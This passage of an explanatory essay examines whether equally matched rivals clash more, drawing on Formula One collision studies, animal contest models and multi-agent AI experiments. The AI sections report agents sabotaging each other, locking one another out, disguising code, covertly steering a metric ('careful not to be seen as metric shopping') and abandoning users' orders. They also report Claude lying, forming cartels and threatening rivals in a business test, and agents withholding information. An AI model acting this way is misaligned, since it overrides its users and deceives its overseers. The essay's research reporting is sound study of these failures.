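If Ben had beaten Cal in all four races, the two would score 0.42 instead of 0.59. The difference is much smaller in a larger field. Among 23 drivers who otherwise always finish in the same order, two neighbours score 0.85 if they take turns beating each other and 0.79 if one always beats the other. So the measure mostly reflects how close two drivers' results are, and depends little on whether one of them always beats the other.

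The formula also measures results rather than skill. Finishing positions depend partly on the car and the team, so a very good driver in a slow car can count as equivalent to an average driver in a fast one. Because the formula divides by the largest distance between any two drivers at the time, the most different pair always scores 0, however close the field is. The study can therefore show which pairs within a field are most likely to collide, but not whether a closely matched field has more collisions than a widely spread one.

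### Similar results and collisions

In their simplest model, Piezunka and colleagues used each pair's average structural equivalence to predict whether the two drivers ever collided. The coefficient was 2.36, so an increase in equivalence from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a collision by e^2.36, or about 10.6. Most comparisons between pairs involve a much smaller difference, such as 0.2, which multiplies the odds by 1.6.

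This model has no other variables, so it doesn't account for how many races each pair of drivers shared. Pairs shared 20 on average, and those who shared more had more chances to collide.

The main models estimate the probability that a particular pair of drivers collides in a particular race. They adjust for the distance between the two on the starting grid and for differences in championship points, rank, age and experience. They also adjust for the track, the year, whether the two were teammates, and how often each had collided before. With these controls, structural equivalence still predicted collisions.

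A further check compared each pair of drivers only with itself, testing whether the two were more likely to collide when their records were more alike than usual. This rules out permanent traits, such as an aggressive driving style, as the explanation. The effect remained, but the estimate depends on the few pairs that ever collided, at most 506 of 9,668.

When Piezunka and colleagues then split the data, they detected the effect among drivers close in age, among pairs with many points, later in the season and in good weather. They could not detect it among drivers further apart in age, among pairs with few points, early in the season or in dangerous weather.

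These splits are weaker evidence than the overall result. An effect that is statistically significant in one half of the data but not the other may still be the same size in both, especially when 506 collisions are divided between them. The measure is also noisy early in the season because it uses only a few races. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that the effect appeared only when drivers' positions in the table of results were stable. But a stable table is also more precise, so noise remains a possible explanation.

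The weather result also needs to be replicated. The paper presents it as a prediction, but the researchers' own summary, *Are You on a Collision Course with a Workplace Rival?* in INSEAD Knowledge, introduces it as a surprise. Their explanation is that drivers worry less about status when they fear for their safety.

### Gould's theory of unclear rank

The hypothesis came from the sociologist Roger Gould, who argued in *Collision of Wills* that people are more likely to fight when they are social equals than when one clearly outranks the other. When rank is established, both people know who should give way. Without an established rank, each may expect the other to give way, and a trivial dispute can escalate because backing down would establish who ranks lower.

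According to City Journal's *Primal Struggle for Dominance*, Gould's evidence included data from US cities and Indian villages showing that people were four to eight times as likely to kill someone of equal status as someone of higher or lower status.

One driver may steer towards another and leave the other to choose between braking and crashing. If both think they are entitled to the position, neither brakes. Piezunka and colleagues quote the former world champion Damon Hill: "if I am pushed, I will push back".

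The theory fits the main result but not its timing. If unclear rank causes collisions, they should be most common among equals early in the season, before anybody knows the order. The effect appeared only later. The paper suggests that drivers can dismiss an early similarity as a fluke, but can no longer ignore a rival who has matched them for months. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that company mergers cause conflict by wiping out an established order.

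Equals sometimes yield to each other. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The Deference Between Us* describes research in which people who worried about their status deferred more to their peers than to their bosses. Such groups waste time because everybody is too polite to take charge.

### Time spent side by side

A simpler explanation is that evenly matched drivers spend more of the race near each other. If two cars start together and one is 0.1 seconds a lap faster, they stay within a second of each other for 10 laps. If it is a full second a lap faster, they stay that close for only one lap. If the risk of a collision is the same on every lap that two cars run within a second of each other, the evenly matched pair is about ten times as likely to collide, even without any rivalry.

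This is compatible with the evidence from roads. Drivers travelling at different speeds encounter each other more often, but their encounters are shorter than those between drivers at the same speed. Which pairs have more accidents depends on whether the danger comes from the number of encounters or the time spent in them.

Piezunka and colleagues controlled for grid positions to deal with this problem. Qualifying speed sets those positions, so they reflect how close two cars start and, roughly, how similar their pace will be. But some cars are quicker over one qualifying lap than over a race, so past finishing positions could still help predict which cars will run together, even after adjusting for the grid. A better test would count the laps each pair spent close together and compare collisions per lap.

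Some of the other findings fit either explanation. For example, exposure would also produce a clearer effect late in the season if the measure of similarity is more accurate by then. The age result favours Gould's theory, since there is no obvious reason why drivers of similar age would spend more time side by side after adjusting for grid position.

Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Jalopnik's *F1 Drivers More Likely To Hit Each Other If They Are Both* mentions Nico Rosberg and Lewis Hamilton, Mercedes team-mates who collided several times. This may be because they were rivals at the front of the field, or because their nearly identical cars would have kept them close together on the track.

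A car's starting position also matters for first-lap incidents. Dartmouth's *Lights Out and Away We Go* (2024) counted these incidents by starting row and found 18 each for the third and eighth rows, but few for the front and back rows. The two drivers on the front row start next to each other and are usually well matched, yet they seldom have an incident, perhaps because nobody is in front of them. The counts are small, so the exact ranking of the rows may be due to chance.

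### Giving way to a faster car

Durand, Piezunka and Reineke (2025), in *Difference in Deference*, tested more directly whether similar drivers refuse to yield. They studied lapping, in which a driver who is nearly a full lap behind has to let a faster car through. Officials wave blue flags and can penalise a driver who blocks, but the slower driver still has some choice about how quickly to move over. They used timing data from 7,122 lappings between 2011 and 2019 to measure the faster car's average speed on the lap in which it passed.

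The faster car lost more speed when the two drivers had similar records that season, judged by the same measure of structural equivalence. The estimated loss was 1.64 km/h across the measure's full range and 0.32 km/h for one standard deviation. The average speed on these laps was 197 km/h, so losing 0.32 km/h adds about 0.15 seconds to a lap of a 5 km track.

This is better evidence for Gould's mechanism than the collision counts, because the two cars have already met and one is plainly slower that day. The model also adjusts for traffic, the drivers' longer-term status and the difference in their speeds on the previous lap. But the effect is small, and the study measures delay rather than crashes. Durand and colleagues describe their models as correlational.

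Drivers also had practical reasons for not yielding. They held up the faster car more when they were fighting a third driver for position, or when the delay could help a team-mate. Romain Grosjean, whom officials penalised for blocking Hamilton in Singapore, said he had been fighting for position himself and could not move over straight away.

The two studies share an author and a measure, and no independent team appears to have published a replication of the collision result. In *How Good Is Competition?*, Greve (2018) accepts the finding and applies it to companies that make employees compete for promotion, but does not test it on new data.

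### Fights between animals

Biologists have more theory and data on whether equals fight harder. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses a contest over something worth *V*, in which an injured animal loses *D*. Each animal can escalate or display, and an animal that displays retreats if the other escalates. If nothing distinguishes the two animals and *D* is larger than *V*, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*. With *V* = 2 and *D* = 10, each animal escalates 20% of the time, so both escalate in 4% of contests.

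Now suppose that one animal arrived first and both know it. A stable strategy is for the first to escalate and the latecomer to retreat, so they never fight. This can work even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The reverse rule, in which the first animal retreats, is equally stable in this case, so the animals avoid fights only if they follow the same rule, much as drivers have to agree on which side to pull over for an ambulance. Fights return if the animals have imperfect information about who arrived first.

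In this model, animals avoid fights when both sides recognise a difference between them. A gap in ability can be that difference, but only if the animals can see it.

Other models predict how long a fight lasts. The biologist Geoffrey Parker introduced the term *resource holding potential*, meaning fighting ability, in 1974. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) traces one family of models to that work. In these *self-assessment* models, each animal continues until it reaches its own limit, which the weaker one does first. In the *mutual-assessment* model that Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983, each animal compares itself with its opponent and leaves once it judges itself weaker. A large difference soon becomes obvious, but evenly matched animals take longer to tell which is weaker and may escalate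 to more dangerous behaviour.

Short fights between unequal animals do not prove that the animals assess each other. Suppose strong animals can last 10 minutes and weak ones 5, and all of them ignore their opponent's strength. Each fight ends when the weaker animal reaches its limit, so two strong animals fight for 10 minutes, and a strong and a weak one for 5. Two weak animals also fight for 5 minutes, which shows that the 10-minute fight lasted longer because both animals were strong, not because they were equal.

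*Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale* shows how researchers can narrow down the explanation. Fights were shorter when the fish differed more in size (correlation −0.47), which all the main models predict. But fights were also shorter when the larger fish was larger, which would not happen if each fish fought until its own effort exhausted it. The smaller fish may have judged its opponent's strength, or the larger fish may have worn the smaller one down faster.

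Massote and colleagues combined results from 36 species. In the 22 species that fight with weapons such as claws, fights on average lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength made no consistent difference, as self-assessment predicts. Massote and colleagues had expected mutual assessment to be common in these species, because it avoids damaging fights that the weaker animal would lose anyway. Among the 14 species with less dangerous fights, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

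In most armed species, being evenly matched does not by itself seem to prolong a fight, possibly because the loser may never get another chance to mate. In some fig wasps, for example, males that lose can rarely reproduce, and rivals often fight to the death.

Equality may matter more before a fight than during it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, states that most species signal and assess each other, at least to some extent, before a physical fight. Massote and colleagues also cite species that assess each other during displays but fight to their own limits once they use their weapons. A visible gap in ability could then prevent many fights without shortening those that start.

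Animals also differ in whom they attack. *The dynamics of dominance*, a review, describes some groups in which animals close in rank fight most, others in which animals mainly bully those far below them, and others in which rank differences don't affect who fights whom. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* notes that these habits vary even within a species. Conflict between near-equals is therefore common in nature but not universal.

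### Conditions for conflict between equals

Piezunka and colleagues name three conditions for their result. The rivals must not see leaving or trying harder as a better option, must be unable to join forces against others, and must not have learned to guard against overreacting to each other. The form of the contest also matters, since sprinters who have to stay in their own lanes cannot collide, however equal they are.

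AI agents will often fail to meet these conditions. An operator can tell a blocked agent to move to another task, and agents that work for the same operator can cooperate. It is also unclear whether AI agents would treat rank as worth defending, as Gould's theory requires.

Exposure does not depend on such a motive. If two agents take jobs from the top of the same list and work at the same pace, they will keep reaching for the next job at the same moment, whereas agents that work at different speeds would more often reach for it at different times. The operator can prevent this with a rule that the first agent to claim a job keeps it, without making the agents unequal, provided that both agents follow the rule and can see who claimed the job first.

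## Coding agents given conflicting orders

Researchers have also put equally capable AI agents into direct conflict, with no rule about which should give way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which tests the company's own Claude models, describes the experiment. Three copies of the same model each ran on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and all three could reach a fourth machine that held a Python program. The researchers told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, none of the copies had information about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

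The three copies had the same skill and administrator rights, so the capability gap within an episode was near zero. Capability varied only between models, so the experiment can show how conflict changes as a uniform population becomes more capable, but not how a capability gap between agents affects conflict.

The conflicting orders guaranteed that the agents would clash, and every model fought. The number of encounters and the chance of interference could vary little, so the models differed mainly in how the fights ended and how long they lasted.

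### How the fights ended

The copies soon treated each other as saboteurs. They undid each other's work, stopped each other's programs, cut off accounts and disguised the code that did these things. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types. In a settlement by force, one agent locks the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refuse to continue. In a truce, all three agree on a resolution. The fourth type covers episodes that did not settle within four hours.

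Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, and its long-run rate on this task is probably between 94% and 99%. Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The truce figure counts episodes by how they ended. It therefore includes some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which an agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. During the lockout, these episodes would have looked like settlements by force. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated, and can use force sooner. Anthropic does not report how much work the agents destroyed, so faster settlement cannot be taken to mean less damage.

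### What happened to the users' orders

In many truces, the agents apologised in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead compared the program's performance in each language and kept the language that performed best. In one case the Rust agent proposed an objective test it expected Rust to win, and its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

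Equals with no established ranking, like the Formula One drivers, have no obvious reason to yield to each other, and the contest gave them one. But the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement among the agents. An evaluator who only counted truces would score that as a success.

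The commentary also argues that the 98% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, where agents seldom have both incompatible orders and full control of a shared machine. An operator can withhold administrator rights, which would prevent most lockouts, or have somebody choose one language before work starts.

### Capability or training

Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability, so the truces may reflect a change in disposition. A LessWrong forum post with the same title as Anthropic's report, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, contains a guess that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate.

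Training has previously changed how Claude treats rivals. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened other agents in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in the conflict over languages could have a similar cause.

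Anthropic's explanation involves both capability and disposition. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It also suspects that a model that can work longer without help needs better judgement about when to stop and ask a human.

### Requests that one program could satisfy

No single program could satisfy all three of Anthropic's users. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder conflict, in which a joint solution exists but neither agent has been asked to find it. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Each developer's agent may rewrite the same line of code to suit its own request, although one line could satisfy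 both.

The researchers built 85 tasks of this kind. They checked that each request had a working solution, that mechanically combining the two solutions failed, and that a joint solution was possible. In another 70 tasks, the two agents wrote separate pieces of code that had to fit together. Both agents in a pair ran the same model.

| Share of tasks solved | One agent with both requests | Two agents, unaware of each other |
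|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requests, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| Conflicting requests, average of open-weight models | 60% | 19% |
| Pieces that must fit, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Pieces that must fit, average of open-weight models | 72% | 53% |

The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse than Opus when one agent had both requests, but their success rates fell by a smaller proportion when two agents split the work. On the conflicting requests, Opus kept 26% of its solo success rate and the open-weight models kept 32%. On the pieces that had to fit together, Opus kept 66% and the open-weight models kept 74%. The comparison covers only four models, so the difference may not hold more widely, but the results don't suggest that a stronger model coordinates better with its own copies.

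Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. They did better when they took turns, succeeding on around half of the tasks. Mediratta and colleagues doubt that this would work for large groups, since each of 100 agents might have to wait for the other 99.

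### Up to 80 agents building one game

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every agent in a group ran the same model, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers told some groups simply to form teams, gave others set roles, and put a "CEO" agent in charge of the rest. These variations made little difference, and all the games were bad.

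The five models differed more in how they shared the code. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, or about 11 and 12 per agent. They merged very few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the merged share fell steeply as the groups grew. The number of pairs of agents whose work could clash rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

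Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. The score is the average proportion of each file that other agents wrote, across the files an agent worked on, weighted by the agent's own share of each file. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9)/1.1, or 0.08. An agent can therefore have a low score even if it made some small edits to other agents' files.

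These models avoided encounters instead of handling them better, as aircraft do by flying at separate levels. That works only if the task divides into parts. In another project, Anthropic's engineers had several copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could fix a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, although none had conflicting orders.

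Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and did a fair amount of work on shared files. It was the newest of the five models, but it belongs to a cheaper and less powerful line than Mythos Preview. Its advantage may therefore come from more recent training rather than greater capability.

### Ten agents with nothing to fight over

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, measured whether agents help each other when they have no reason for conflict and lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder could send a copy. The researchers told all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue. As the optimum, they used the 204 tasks completed by a simple program that always asked,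 always sent and always submitted finished tasks.

To separate unwillingness from inability, they then automated one side of the exchange. In one version the system made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send. In the other it answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

| Tasks completed, as a share of the optimum | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated |
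|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Performance in normal play barely correlated with general capability (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.71). OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. o3 could do the tasks, since it reached 95% when the system answered its requests. In the weaker groups, the agents' private reasoning included explicit decisions to withhold information.

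Eight models are too few to show that capability makes no difference. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of eight would give a statistically significant result only about one time in four. The models are also not independent, since OpenAI made four of them and Google two, and all eight date from 2025.

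The capability measure is also imperfect because it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and answering well in a chat is not the same as skill in a long exchange between agents. The automated versions allow a comparison that doesn't use Chatbot Arena ratings. Across the eight models, the scores with requests automated and the scores with sending automated have a correlation of −0.17. The models that were better at asking and submitting were no more helpful to others, though the sample is just as small.

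The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It fell from 50% in normal play to 17% when the system made the requests, although extra requests should only have helped. In normal play, o3-mini had answered 95% of the requests it received. Yadav and colleagues count the fall as a failure to cooperate, but the agents may have failed to keep up with so many requests.

Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the tasks, and a small payment for sending information helped models that withheld it.

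In a different test, Anthropic found a clearer link between capability and cooperation. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and individual members held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Capability may help more when a group has to recognise which facts matter than when its members only have to pass information on.

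### The same conflict with unequal models

All these experiments used uniform populations of agents. No published study appears to have given conflicting orders to a strong model and a weak one on the same server. Anderson notes that the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' own safety reports are Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

The closest test of capability differences is *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents with separate tasks and deadlines bid credits for time on a shared machine. An agent that started with more credits won early on but not later. Agents that could remember earlier tasks developed lasting rules, such as returning favours, and newer frontier models did this more than older or lighter ones. However, credits give an agent power, not skill, and a scheduler controlled access to the machine, so agents had to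 bargain for their turns.

Suppose one strong agent and two weak ones receive Anthropic's conflicting orders. If the strong agent uses its advantage to win, it will lock the others out before they can respond. Agents would then settle conflicts by force more quickly and more often than if they were all strong, and the weak agents' users would nearly always lose. This might do less damage to the server than four hours of mutual sabotage, but a human would have less time to notice and intervene.

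The strong agent could instead use its advantage to reach a settlement. It might briefly lock the others out to stop the damage, then restore their access and propose a truce, as some Mythos agents did with equally capable agents. In that case, the mixed group should reach more truces than one would expect from the uniform populations.

The weak agents might also prevent a truce, because a truce needs everyone's agreement. Suppose three strong agents reach a truce 98% of the time and three weak ones 10% of the time (an invented figure), and that each agent agrees or refuses independently. A strong agent then agrees with probability 0.98^(1/3) = 0.993, and a weak one with probability 0.10^(1/3) = 0.464. One strong agent and two weak ones would reach a truce in 0.993 × 0.464² = 21% of episodes. The average rate for the uniform populations, weighted by the number of agents of each type, is 39%.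 A measured rate well above 39% would suggest that the strong agent gets the others to agree. A rate near 21% would suggest that the weak agents keep refusing if many episodes end unresolved, or that the strong agent wins by force if many end in lockouts.

To keep disposition the same, researchers could use three copies of one model and handicap two of them, for instance by slowing them down or removing their administrator rights. They would also need to rotate the languages among the agents, because Rust programs usually run faster, which gives the Rust agent an advantage in any contest of speed.

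## Strong and weak models solving a maze together

Researchers have paired strong and weak models that share a goal, so conflicting orders can't be the cause of any trouble between them. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. It also paired some of them with different models.

The mazes were grids of 6 by 6 cells, about 30% of them walls, and the shortest route took 7 to 9 steps on average. Each agent received a text map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any format for up to 50 turns. They moved one step at a time, and only when both agreed on the step. Another model then extracted the route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the real maze under many possible coordinate systems.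 The score was

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position the pair reached. On an 8-step route, a pair that stops 2 steps short scores 0.75, a pair that never moves scores 0, and a pair that ends up 10 steps away scores −0.25. This gives generous partial credit. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, although they completed only 1% of their mazes.

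### Working with a copy

About half of the models solved nearly every maze when they could see all of it. When one agent received both half-maps and had to combine them, about a third of the models did significantly worse. Almost all of them did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

The loss varied widely. GPT-5 still scored 0.99 with a copy of itself and o3 scored 0.88, but GPT-5-nano scored 0.38. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs tended to lose the most. Larger models usually did better, with exceptions such as xAI's Grok 3, which scored 0.41 while the smaller Grok 3 Mini scored 0.90.

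In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 read coordinates in opposite orders. The first agent wrote positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second assumed (column, row). The start was (1,1) and the goal (5,5), which mean the same thing in either order, so nothing looked wrong at first. When the first agent reported that (1,2) was open, it meant row 1, column 2. The second agent read this as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. The first agent added to the confusion by also listing (2,1) as open, although that cell was hidden on its map.

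The two agents had identical training and skill but still did not share a convention. In the simulation with American and Indian driving rules, the two sides had learned different conventions in training, whereas here a single model used two conventions.

### Pairs of unequal models

Davidson and colleagues published scores for 33 pairs of different models, with results for each model going first. The table shows seven of these pairs. "Halfway" is the midpoint between the scores the two models got when each was paired with a copy of itself.

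| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger with a copy | Weaker with a copy | Halfway | Mixed, stronger opens | Mixed, weaker opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4, Grok 3 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 Mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
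| Grok 3, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the two opening orders, only 3 of the 33 pairs scored higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. They did so by at most 0.025, and many other pairs scored well below it. The stronger agent could veto any bad move, but it still could not see the half of the map visible only to its partner.

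The 33 mixed pairs scored an average of 0.008 above the halfway score, which allows for their lower average capability. Sixteen pairs were above it and 17 below. Their maze completion rate was 3 percentage points above halfway. The composition effect was therefore close to zero on average, although it ranged from −0.11 to +0.18 for individual pairs.

Some of that range comes from the grading. Two of the three largest positive effects involve Claude Sonnet 4, whose copies sometimes split up to explore separately. The grader counted this as failure, which lowered the score for two copies of Sonnet 4 working together and made its mixed pairs look better by comparison.

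A more capable partner was not always more helpful. Gemini Flash-Lite averaged 0.66 with Gemini Flash but only 0.56 with Gemini Pro, although Pro did better than Flash when each worked with a copy of itself. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Pro wrote very short messages. Two copies of Pro could work with these, but a weaker partner seemed to need more explanation.

Some weak models made less progress on average together than with copies of themselves. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini Flash-Lite were one such pair, but they completed more mazes together. They finished 7% to 10%, depending on which model started, compared with 4% for two copies of Flash-Lite and 1% for two copies of GPT-4.1-mini.

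### Who opens the conversation

In 25 of the 33 pairs, the score was higher when the stronger model went first. The advantage averaged 0.07 across all pairs. It was 0.15 for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which completed 52% of mazes when o3 went first and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini did.

The opening messages suggest why. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, described its map, proposed a first move and asked for the cells it was missing. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, it explained what the map symbols meant but not how it would refer to positions, and o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it planned one step at a time instead of putting the whole map together first.

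Davidson and colleagues turned this into a method they call *relay inference*. A strong model opens the conversation, then a copy of the weak model takes over its role. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini Flash-Lite. The message gave the weak agents a shared way of describing the maze. It could not have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message.

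The reverse arrangement worked less well. Two weak agents began, and o3 replaced one of them after two, four, six or eight turns. The longer the weak agents had talked, the less o3 could improve the result. Davidson and colleagues think o3 imitated the conversation it had joined. In some runs, o3 may also have joined too late, since the game ends when a pair steps into a wall.

The advantage of having the stronger model start may not extend to other tasks. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and timetables, and again each agent had half of the information. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 when GPT-5 started and 0.76 when GPT-4.1-nano did. In two other strong-weak pairs, the order made almost no difference.

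Sun and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require a strong model. They told both agents to give a source for each claim, ask each other a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recheck the answer before finishing. In pairs of identical models, these instructions recovered about 38% of the performance lost by working in pairs instead of alone. Most of that loss came from the conversation itself, since a single agent given both halves of the puzzle scored 93% to 99% as high as one given the complete puzzle.

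### Disagreements between partners

A low score can have many causes, so Davidson and colleagues also looked for open disagreement, which is closer to interference between agents. Two language models labelled conversations from 53 pairings, counting a pair separately depending on which partner spoke first. The partners disagreed in about half of the conversations, either over facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, or over strategy and notation.

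Pairs of identical models had 0.60 times the odds of disagreeing that pairs of different models had, after adjustment for each agent's strength and the company that made it. For example, if different models disagreed in 50% of conversations, identical ones would disagree in about 38%.

It is unclear whether this reflects equal capability, because identical models also share their training and habits. Coming from the same company multiplied the odds by 0.83, which was not statistically significant. But the analysis sorted models into only three levels of strength and had no term for the gap between partners, so the 0.60 figure could combine the effects of equal capability and of being the same model.

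The maze scores don't settle this either. Grok 3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored almost the same when each was paired with a copy of itself, but they averaged only 0.29 together, so equal ability alone wasn't enough for them to do well as a pair. Mixed pairs from the same company averaged 0.02 above the halfway score, and mixed pairs from different companies averaged 0.01 below it, a negligible difference. A better test would compare disagreements between equally strong models from different companies with disagreements between unequal models from the same company.

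Fewer disagreements are not necessarily better. Conversations opened by weak models appeared to contain fewer of them, possibly because weak models accept more of what they are told. In one run, Grok 3 Mini proposed a correct move and Gemini Flash wrongly objected. Grok 3 Mini went back over the map with its partner until Gemini Flash saw the mistake. If Grok 3 Mini had given way, the two would have avoided the argument but lost a good move.

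### Whether the weak partner limits the pair

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about pairs of one strong and one weak agent. Sun and colleagues conclude that such a pair performs closer to the level of its stronger member. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the weak member is the bottleneck, and that the pair can do worse than two weak agents. Its strong agents were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and its weak agents were Qwen and Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters.

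| Study and task | Two weak | Two strong | Halfway | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun: puzzles, GPT-4.1-nano with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Sun: puzzles, GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Sun: puzzles, GPT-4.1-nano with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Wang: school mathematics | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Wang: short Python programs | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
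| Wang: delivery routes | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

(Sun and colleagues define the scores for single models inconsistently, once as two copies working together and once as one model working alone. The table uses the first definition, which fits their other results better. Under the second, the mixed pairs would probably be even further above halfway, because most models do worse with a copy than alone.)

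A difference between the tasks could explain both results. In the puzzles, either agent can assemble the information and work out the answer, so a strong agent can do most of the reasoning once its partner has shared the facts. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' worked example, the strong agent writes a plan and the weak agent carries it out. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle that is 8 cm long and whose width is 3 cm less than its length. The strong agent's plan was correct, but the weak agent answered 25 instead of 40.

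The structure of a task can decide whether mixing strong and weak agents helps. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, independently of each other. If a pair succeeds when at least one agent is right, two strong agents succeed 99% of the time, two weak ones 75%, and a mixed pair 95%, which is 8 points above halfway between the other two. If both agents have to be right, the figures are 81%, 25% and 45%, and the mixed pair is 8 points below halfway. In both cases the size of the composition effect is half the square of the difference in accuracy, (0.9 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.08. The maze has features of both cases, since one agent can plan the route but both must approve each step, which may be why its mixed pairs came out near halfway.

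This calculation cannot explain all of the shortfall that Wang, Zhu and colleagues found. If both agents had to be right, their results for uniform pairs imply that mixed pairs would score less than 4 points below halfway, but they scored 11 to 23 points below it. The division of labour explains the shortfall better. If the weak agent always writes the final answer, a mixed pair should do about as well as two weak agents, and these pairs scored within 7 points of that.

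Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to cognitive overload, meaning that the weak agents could not follow complex guidance. This is possible for such small models, but in the maze, a detailed opening message from o3 helped weaker partners, so detailed guidance does not always overwhelm weaker agents.

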